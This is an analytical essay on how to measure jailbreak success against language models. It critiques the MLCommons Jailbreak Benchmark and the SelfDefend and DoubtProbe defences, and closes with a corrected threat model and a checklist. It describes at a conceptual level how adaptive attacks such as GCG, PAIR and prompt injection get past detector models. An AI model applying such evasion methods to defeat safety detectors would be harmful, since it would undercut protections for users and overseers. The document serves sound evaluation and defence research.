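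The per-adversary rate is the hardest to measure because each tester provides only one observation. If ten testers all fail, the share of similar testers who would succeed could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* uses cost as another way to describe what an adversary needs.

### What repeated attempts can prove

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$. When *p* is 1%, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

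The same reasoning shows how much a run of failures proves. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%. A tester who sees 300 failures can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no more than about 1%. For *n* failures and no successes, the upper limit is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If 300 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be close to 1%. At that rate, an adversary would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 100 attempts, so 300 failures are weak evidence that a model can resist a persistent adversary. To show with 95% confidence that an adversary with *k* attempts has at most a 5% chance of success, a tester needs about 58 times *k* failures and no successes, or about 58,000 failures for an adversary with 1,000 attempts.

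These calculations assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that results are independent. Under truly deterministic decoding, sending one prompt 300 times gives only one observation. With random decoding, a tester might sample ten responses to each of 30 prompts. The sample size for estimating what share of such prompts can work is then 30, not 300, and the upper limit is about 10%.

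An adversary who learns from refusals may do better on later attempts, while one whose account the provider suspends will do worse. Putting the average per-attempt rate into the formula overstates how many goals the adversary will achieve when the rate differs between goals. It gives 63% for all three models above, although only Model A has that per-goal rate.

Even when the attempts are independent, the limit applies only to the method that produced them. Three hundred failures with one attack don't show how often a different attack would work, so they can't be used to set a limit on the success rate of an adversary who may send any prompt.

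### Forecasting rare successes from smaller samples

Directly testing for rare successes takes a very large number of responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* sent 313 harmful requests to five models without a jailbreak. Under greedy decoding, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

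With 10,000 samples per request, even a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 63% of requests.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, forecast the per-goal rate from fewer attempts. A simple forecast estimates each goal's success rate separately, so it assigns zero to any goal that failed 100 times in a row. Some of those goals would succeed within 1,000 attempts. Feng and colleagues instead assume that the goals' success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to all the results together. If $S_n$ is the share of goals achieved within *n* attempts, their forecast for a larger number *N* is

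$$S_N \approx 1 - (1 - S_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where α comes from the fitted distribution. For example, if 60% of goals succeed within 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 84%. If every goal had the same success rate, it would be 99.99%.

Tests of the forecasting method covered three attacks, two models and two judges on 159 goals. Forecasts of the result after 1,000 attempts, based on 100 attempts per goal, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. An attack's ranking can also depend on the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, one attack was weaker than another on the first attempt but stronger by the fifteenth.

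*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of distribution and saves effort by sampling some problems more than others. Both methods assume that every goal will eventually succeed, because a beta distribution gives zero probability to a success rate of exactly zero, so they can't show that a model will never fulfil a certain goal. The forecasts also apply only to the attack, model, judge and type of goal used to collect the data.

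Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, increased the number of prompts instead of repeating attempts on each goal. They estimated each prompt's probability of producing a harmful output, then used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set. The negative logarithm of the highest probability fell roughly as a power of the number of prompts. Suppose the best of 100 prompts works once in a million tries and the best of 1,000 works once in 10,000. With ten times as many prompts, the negative base-10 logarithm has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases would reduce it to about 1.8, so the best of 100,000 prompts should work about 1.7% of the time.

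Jones and colleagues tested this on Anthropic models from 2024. When they used 900 prompts to predict the best of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In most of the tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, not the probability of any harmful answer. They assumed that all the prompts came from the same source and that the adversary didn't adapt. The best of 90,000 prompts from one source is only a lower bound on the supremum.

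A newer method, from *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026), needs no access to token probabilities. It splits a rare event into a series of less rare ones. For example, a tester might find the prompts with the worst 10% of responses, search near them for the worst 10% of that group, and find that 30% of the new group reach the target. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.3%.

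The method needed as few as 200 evaluations, but Eshra and colleagues used it to study excessively long and repetitive responses, not harmful content. Response length increases gradually, so it can guide the search. Applying the method to jailbreaks would require a score that rises gradually from refusal to compliance, because a true-or-false judge doesn't measure progress before an attempt succeeds.

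### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 is a good test of how far a measured rate can support a threat model, because its access rules are clear. Each trial gives the attacker black-box access and allows only one text prompt and one response. Three of the eight open-weight models have up to 31 billion parameters, and the other five are larger. Maple and colleagues chose all eight mainly by recent download counts.

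The benchmark has 264 plain harmful requests, called seeds, with 24 in each of eleven hazard categories such as violent crimes, privacy and hate. To find them, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 candidates on 12 models and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. They favoured requests that most models handled safely, and two people made the final selection, so the seeds are not a random sample of harmful requests.

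The results for attacked versions of the seeds cover 11 known jailbreak techniques. Maple and colleagues excluded a twelfth because the automated judge couldn't assess it properly. They tuned the attacks on three development models but didn't adapt them to each target.

The judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2. Legitimization measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and enablement measures whether it gives information that would help someone carry it out. In most categories, a 2 on either score makes a response unsafe, but for privacy and sexual content only enablement counts. A response that gives working instructions for a crime is therefore unsafe even if it condemns the crime. A response that praises the crime without giving useful help is also unsafe, although it might not fulfil an adversary's goal.

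The rise in unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, or 7.57 percentage points, is what the benchmark calls the Resilience Gap:

$$\text{Resilience Gap} = \text{safe rate without attack} - \text{safe rate under attack}.$$

| Hazard category | Plain seeds | Under attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | 2.89 |
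| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

The largest gaps are in the categories where models rarely failed on plain requests, so an attack had more room to raise the failure rate. The plain-request rates come from small samples. The 1.56% for violent crimes is three unsafe responses out of 192, from 24 seeds tested on eight models.

The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller models, which implies an average close to zero for the five larger ones. Maple and colleagues treat the difference as preliminary because they tested so few models. One of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, had also helped generate and tune the attacks, so its gap may be too high.

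### Why three models had negative gaps

The three models that did better under attack than on the ordinary safety test were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. In an earlier version of the benchmark, MLCommons found that none of 39 models did as well under attack as on the ordinary test.

Maple and colleagues suggest that a model may respond harmlessly to a disguised request because it did not understand the request, which is unrelated to safety. They also consider judge errors, such as failing to decode a disguised harmful response, and refusals triggered by a prompt's form. Sending harmless requests in the same form would help to identify these refusals, and Maple and colleagues may test for them separately in future work.

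How they chose the seeds may also have contributed. They screened the candidates with the benchmark's judge, which could have favoured requests whose harmless responses the judge tends to flag. That would raise the rate for plain requests and shrink the gap.

An adversary who can send any prompt can also send the plain request, so its best success rate can't be lower than the rate for plain requests. Under any of these explanations, a negative gap shows that these attacks were, on average, a worse choice than asking directly, not that knowing jailbreaks makes an adversary weaker.

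### How judge errors affect the gap

Maple and colleagues checked the judge against 859 human-labelled responses, most of them labelled by one person. It missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. The measured rates of 11.08% and 18.65% are far below what that second error rate would produce on the benchmark, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the safe responses there, probably because more of them were plain refusals. The size of the difference is unknown.

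The judge's error rates could differ between plain and attacked requests. Suppose the true unsafe rate was 5% in both conditions and the judge caught 83.6% of the unsafe responses. If it also wrongly flagged 7% of safe responses to plain requests and 15% of safe responses to attacks, it would report unsafe rates of about 11% and 18%, and its errors would account for the whole gap. The error rates would have to differ much more to explain the 21-point gap for the smaller models, so that result is harder to attribute to judge error.

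Maple and colleagues advise against treating the absolute rates as precise. They grade each model relative to a reference model, which cancels errors that affect all models equally but not errors that vary with the model or the attack.

### Why the attacks are secret

Maple and colleagues withhold the attack prompts, the code and the identity of the individual attacks. Publishing them could help people misuse the models, especially open-weight ones, because nobody can patch every copy. Developers could also train models on the published prompts and improve their scores without making the models more robust in general. Maple and colleagues also keep the judge's component models and instructions secret, since a developer could tune a model to satisfy the judge.

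Authorised auditors and researchers can inspect the full records under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack code. Everyone else has to trust that the attacks were strong. This is a drawback when the measured success rate is only a lower bound, because a low rate could come from either a robust model or a weak attack.

### What the figures say about arbitrary prompts

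| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Known jailbreaks make some of these models less safe | Yes, most clearly for the smaller models |
| An adversary who can send any prompt succeeds 18.65% of the time | No, this is an average over fixed attacks |
| A model with a negative gap resists jailbreaks | No, a different prompt might work |
| Larger models resist these attacks better than smaller ones | Tentatively, on eight models |
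| Products built on these models are equally vulnerable | No, their filters and system prompts may change the result |

The benchmark's data support a tighter lower bound than 18.65%. Role-play and template attacks produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time on average, compared with 12.0% to 14.9% for four of the other categories. An adversary who can choose among attacks would use the stronger ones, so the adversary's average success rate across the eight models should be at least 35.7%, apart from judge and sampling errors.

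Even that figure assumes that the adversary uses the same category for every request. A closer estimate would be, for each model, the share of the 264 seeds for which the plain request or at least one of the 11 attacks worked. Maple and colleagues could calculate this from their records, but they would first need to check the successes by hand, because 12 attempts per seed give the judge more chances to record a false positive.

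## Checking a published threat model against its own experiments

SelfDefend's threat model uses the common wording: a text-based model, a black-box adversary, arbitrary prompts and an accurate judge. The paper's experiments are more complicated than that, so it is good practice for comparing a threat model with what the researchers tested.

### How SelfDefend works

Wang and colleagues run two language models in parallel. The target answers the user's prompt, but the system holds back the reply. The detector checks the same prompt for harmful content without answering it. If the detector outputs "No", meaning it found none, the user gets the target's reply. Otherwise the user gets a standard refusal that quotes the text the detector flagged.

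The detector can be a second copy of the target, because a model that would answer a disguised request may still classify it as harmful when prompted to check it. This detector has two versions. The direct version has the detector identify which part of the prompt breaks the rules. The intent version has it first summarise what the user wants, which helps when the wording hides the request.

GPT-4 was a good detector but expensive, so Wang and colleagues used its outputs on 38,961 prompts to train small detectors based on Llama 2 7B. These detectors run while the target model is generating its response and often output only one word, so the average extra delay was under a tenth of a second.

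### The reported results

The main evaluation covers ten attack methods, six target models from 2023 and 2024, and seven rival defences. The table shows published success rates for the trained detectors, averaged over the ten attacks.

| Target | No defence | Direct version | Intent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 65% | 15% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | 32% | 11% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12% | 6% | 5% |
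| Llama 2 7B | 58% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama 2 13B | 54% | 13% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 70% | 12% | 11% |

To measure the effect on legitimate users, Wang and colleagues sent 805 ordinary prompts. The direct version reduced the share of prompts answered by 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the target, and the intent version reduced it by less than one point.

The SelfDefend paper reports that its defense beat every rival in 55 of the 60 combinations of attack and target. The discussion names five exceptions, but the results contain a sixth. On Llama 2 13B, a perplexity filter let through 3% of prompts from the white-box attack GCG, while the better version of SelfDefend let through 9%.

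The count also takes whichever version did better in each combination and treats ties as wins. A service using only the direct version would have lost to at least one rival in 13 of the 60 combinations, and one using only the intent version would have lost in ten. Some wins are narrow. For Bengali requests to GPT-3.5, the intent version's 26.0% beat the best rival's 26.7%, a difference of two prompts out of 315.

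### One model in the formula, two in the system

The threat model's formula contains a single model, but an adversary facing SelfDefend has to get past two. Let *d*(*P*) be the probability that the detector passes prompt *P*, and θ(*P*, *G*) the probability that the target's reply fulfils the goal. The two models generate their outputs separately, so the probability of a jailbreak is

$$d(P)\,\theta(P,G).$$

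The best prompt against the target alone may be a poor choice against the whole system. Suppose one prompt works on the target 90% of the time but gets past the detector only 5% of the time, while another works 40% of the time and gets past the detector 50% of the time. The first prompt succeeds against the system 4.5% of the time and the second 20%. An attack that searched using the paper's formula would choose the first.

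The choice of detector matters as much as the choice of target. With GPT-3.5 as both target and detector, the direct version lowered the average success rate only from 65% to 60%, but with the trained detector, it lowered the rate to 15%. Describing the target without the detector therefore doesn't identify the system that produced the result.

The mismatch also distorts the comparison with other defences. For Llama Guard and the perplexity filter, Wang and colleagues report how often a prompt passed the filter, whether or not the target would then have refused. For SelfDefend, they also take the target's refusals into account. When they sent Bengali requests to GPT-4, 7.6% succeeded with no defence, yet the result for Llama Guard 3 is 37.8%. A filter that can only block replies can't make a system five times easier to jailbreak, so the two numbers measure different things.

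On the same test, SelfDefend's intent version scored 4.4%, but its detector alone passed 56.5% of the requests, so most of the refusals came from GPT-4, and Llama Guard 3 was the better detector. Averaged over all attacks on four of the targets, SelfDefend's direct detector alone passed 22.0% of prompts, its intent detector 18.4% and Llama Guard 3 26.3%. SelfDefend still did better on average, but by much less than the main results suggest.

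### Any prompt, or a fixed list

The stated adversary may send any prompt. The main tests ran SelfDefend against 1,000 handwritten jailbreaks shared online, prompts from eight automated attacks on JailbreakBench's 100 goals, and 315 requests in Bengali, the only language in the multilingual category. None of the automated attacks in these tests searched for prompts that get past SelfDefend itself, so the success rates are only lower bounds on what the stated adversary could achieve.

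GCG's prompts came from an attack on Vicuna 7B that used the model's weights. An adversary with only black-box access to the target could still do this, because anyone can download Vicuna. But the threat model should list other models among the adversary's resources, including GPT-4, which wrote the prompts for two of the attacks.

The GCG results also can't represent an adversary who has the target's own weights. Three of the six targets have public weights, and the threat model doesn't clearly rule this adversary out.

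The threat model states no limit on the adversary's attempts, but the attacks in the experiments had limits. One could send the target up to 10,000 queries in total, and another up to 1,000. These limits are reasonable, but they appear in the description of the experiments, where a reader checking what the adversary can do may not look.

Finally, the refusal message quotes the text that the detector flagged, so an attacker learns which words to change. The quotation is a helpful explanation for users, as Wang and colleagues say, but the threat model should list it among the things the adversary can see.

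### The assumed judge and the real one

For nine of the ten attacks, the target's reply counted as a jailbreak unless it contained a phrase from a list of refusals. In a test by Chao and colleagues, this kind of string matching agreed with experts only 56% of the time. For the Bengali requests, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge, because the replies would not contain English phrases.

The lists also differ between targets. The one for GPT and Claude models has 29 phrases, including "illegal" and "OpenAI", so a reply that gave full instructions for a crime but called it illegal would count as a refusal. The Llama 2 list has 12 phrases and doesn't include "illegal", so the same reply from Llama 2 would count as a jailbreak. The Mistral list has nine phrases, including "focus on", which could easily appear in harmful advice. Success rates for different targets are therefore not strictly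 comparable.

The first set of experiments, with GPT models, capped replies at 128 tokens. A reply of that length is enough to show whether the model refused, but often too short to show whether it would have given useful instructions.

In Nguyen and colleagues' tests of eight attacks on three models, keyword matching gave an average success rate of 68.3%, compared with 26.8% for a Qwen3 model applying StrongREJECT's criteria. For PAIR on Llama 2 7B, the rates were 88% and 8%. The largest gap was for requests translated into less common languages, which succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching and 2.7% by the Qwen3 judge. The Qwen3 judge may have made mistakes of its own, but when Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of these replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is clearly not a jailbreak.

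The judge's errors may not cancel out when a paper compares a model with and without a defence. Suppose a judge flags 60 of 100 replies from the undefended model, 20 of the 60 are harmful, and a defence cuts the number flagged to ten. The paper would report an 83% reduction, but the true reduction would be 50% if all ten flagged replies are harmful and 100% if none are.

A researcher repeating the evaluation today would have better judges available. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of responses that people had labelled. The most accurate, JADES, breaks each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. On the two sets, it agreed with the human labels 92.3% and 95.2% of the time and wrongly marked 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attempts as successful. JADES's developers created one of the datasets, which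 may favour it, but JADES was also the most accurate on the other.

Newer judges also make the opposite mistake, counting real jailbreaks as failed attempts. The panel of three models behind FAR.AI's leaderboard wrongly flagged only 2.3% of failed attempts, but Timm and colleagues found that it missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks. A defence tested with that panel could look safer than it is.

### What the adaptive tests add

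Wang and colleagues anticipated some of these objections and tested the defence against attacks that could adapt to it. They deserve credit for this, since Nasr and colleagues complain that many papers skip this step and reuse generic attacks such as GCG unchanged.

In the first test, PAIR and two other black-box attacks searched for prompts against the whole system, on four of the targets. The average success rate was 17% for the direct version and 16% for the intent version, compared with 11% and 12% for prompts the same attacks had prepared without the defence. When Wang and colleagues put Llama Guard 3 in the detector's place, the average was 20%, and SelfDefend's advantage was two to four percentage points. This is the fairest comparison in the paper, because every detector worked with the same targets and faced attacks on the complete system.

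The second, harder test used Llama 2 7B, with one component of each prompt aimed at the target and another at the detector. GCG, which used the weights of both models, succeeded 32% of the time against the direct version, up from 4% for the prompts prepared on Vicuna. Against the intent version, it succeeded only 4% of the time. Wang and colleagues average the 32% with the direct version's results against two weaker attacks to get 19.3%, and describe its robustness as encouraging. But an adversary can choose the strongest attack, so the 32% is more informative.

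They also attacked the detectors alone. GCG got past the direct detector only 8% of the time, but past Llama Guard 100% of the time. The 8% can't be the most GCG could achieve, because at least 32% of prompts got past the same direct detector in the previous test.

In the last test, an automated prompt injection tool tried to distract the detector into answering "No" to harmful requests. It succeeded on 21% of requests against the direct detector and 17% against the intent detector. Wang and colleagues consider these rates low, though roughly one harmful request in five is a lot for a detector to miss. The tool could read the detector's output, which a normal user can't, and the test didn't check whether the target would have complied with the requests that got through.

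A later outside test produced more varied results. *SelfGrader* (2026), which proposes a competing detector, ran three adaptive attacks against SelfDefend on Llama 3 8B. Their success rates ranged from 1% to 59% against the direct version and from 3% to 22% against the intent version.

The adaptive tests largely fix the mismatch between one model and two, and they replace a fixed list with a limited search, but they don't address the judge. They also support a more modest conclusion than the main results do. The intent version made every tested attack less effective, often by a lot, but three ordinary black-box attacks still succeeded against the defended systems about one time in six.

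### DoubtProbe's two-part objective

DoubtProbe, published in June 2026, corrects the formula. If DEF(*Q*) is the defence's decision on a prompt *Q* and *R* is the target's response, the objective that Yin and colleagues give the adversary is

$$\sup_{Q} \; \Pr\big[\text{DEF}(Q)=\text{Pass} \;\wedge\; \text{JUDGE}(R)=\text{True}\big].$$

The symbol ∧ means "and", so both conditions must hold. This version of the judge no longer takes a goal *G*, so the formula is vaguer than SelfDefend's about what the adversary wants. In the experiments, however, the judge received the original request.

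DoubtProbe also checks the prompt while the target writes its answer. One branch turns the prompt into a structured summary, reconstructs the request from the summary alone, and compares the two. Jailbreaks that hide a request in code or unusual formatting tend to lose information in this process, and the branch flags prompts that do. The other branch checks whether the original request is harmful. If either branch flags the prompt, the user gets a refusal.

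Yin and colleagues compared their method with SelfDefend, using Qwen2.5 72B as the target model. They used GPT-4o as the judge after finding that it agreed with the majority of three human experts on 98.3% of sampled responses.

| | No defence | SelfDefend, direct | SelfDefend, intent | DoubtProbe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success over nine prompt sets | 23.7% | 14.5% | 8.7% | 3.3% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 42.8% | 39.2% | 37.4% | 24.9% |
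| Random-search attack | 83.0% | 47.0% | 4.0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 45.1% | 19.5% | 15.9% | 4.9% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.1% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 1.9% |

SelfDefend still helped with a better judge and a newer target, and its intent version was again stronger. But SelfDefend had little effect on the handwritten jailbreaks, which were also the hardest for DoubtProbe. These prompts often use role-play in fluent language, so the reconstruction loses nothing that would reveal them as attacks.

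All the figures in the table come from fixed prompts. In a separate test with 100 goals, three attacks searched for prompts that would work against DoubtProbe itself, and succeeded 4%, 10% and 22% of the time. The 10% is for PAIR and depends on a change to the scoring. PAIR normally counts only a score of 10 out of 10 as a success, and no attempt scored that high, so its success rate would have been 0%. After reading sample responses, Yin and colleagues decided that a 9 was already harmful enough to count. They were probably right, and the change made their own defence look worse, but it shows that the reported success rate can depend on the threshold.

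Two of the paper's averages don't match its detailed results. The summary gives a success rate of 10.0% on JailbreakBench prompts with DoubtProbe, but none of the JailbreakBench sets in the detailed results is above 4.9%. The higher figure probably includes the handwritten jailbreaks, which came from another source. For code-based prompts, the stated rate without a defence is 15.2%, but the five equal-sized groups in the set average 24.2%. Neither discrepancy changes which defence did best.

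A more serious disagreement is over how well rival defences perform. Wang and colleagues and Yin and colleagues both tested Llama Guard 2 on the same 805 ordinary prompts. It passed 99.1% of them in the first paper, but the system refused 71.3% in the second. Different judges can't plausibly explain such a large gap, so at least one group probably set up Llama Guard 2 in a way that doesn't represent normal use. A defence can look good because its competitors were badly configured, and sometimes a reader can discover this only by comparing papers.

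### A corrected threat model

The following statement would suit a new evaluation of a defence like SelfDefend. The numbers are examples.

> The target is the complete defended system: an answering model, a detector with a fixed detection prompt, and a rule that releases the answer only if the detector outputs "No". Otherwise, the user receives a refusal that quotes the flagged text. An appendix gives each model's version, system prompt, decoding settings and maximum response length. The adversary has 100 published goals and succeeds on a goal if the system releases a response that gives substantial help with it. An automated judge, unrelated to the detector and to any model that guides the attacks, screens the released responses. Two people check every response it flags and a random sample of the others, and we report the judge's error rates for each attack. The adversary can send text messages,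 each in a new conversation, and sees whatever a user sees, including the quoted text. It can't write the system prompt or the start of the reply. It knows how the defence works and has the detector's weights, but not the answering model's. It may use any other model to prepare its messages, which don't have to be in natural language. It may send up to 1,000 messages per goal and choose each one after seeing the earlier results. We report the share of goals achieved within 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 messages. We do not consider images, audio, longer conversations, content from tools, poisoned training data or changes to the models' weights. Our success rates are lower bounds on what this adversary could achieve.

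In symbols, let *a* be the adversary's strategy for choosing messages, *n* the number of goals and *k* the number of messages allowed for each. If $P_{i,t}$ is message number *t* for goal $G_i$ and $R_{i,t}$ is the answering model's response to it, the objective is

$$\sup_{a}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Pr\big[\,D(P_{i,t})=\text{No} \;\wedge\; \text{JUDGE}(R_{i,t},G_i)=\text{True} \;\text{ for some } t\le k\,\big],$$

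where *D* is the detector's output. The supremum is over strategies, because an adversary who learns from refusals doesn't settle on one prompt in advance.

The threat model deliberately gives the adversary the detector's weights, because a small detector is easy to copy or steal and the GCG result of 32% shows how much its secrecy might matter. A developer who is confident of keeping the weights secret could remove this access, but should then report results both with and without it. The evaluation should also send harmless requests through the same system with the same settings, since a detector that blocked everything would score perfectly against this adversary.

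### A checklist for any jailbreak paper

1. Does the formula describe the system that the researchers tested, including its filters? Do the results for rival defences describe complete systems too?
2. Did the attacks search against the defended system, or did they reuse prompts prepared without the defence?
3. Which models, weights and outputs did the attacks use, and does the threat model list them all?
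4. How many attempts did each attack get, and does the success rate refer to attempts or to goals?
5. What did the judge count as success, and how often was it wrong on responses from this study?
6. Does the main claim rely on choosing the best version of the defence for each test?
7. What was the highest success rate of any attack in the paper, including the appendices, and does the conclusion take it into account?
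8. How many harmless requests did the system refuse with the same settings?
9. Does the conclusion cover only the kinds of input and attack that the researchers tested?
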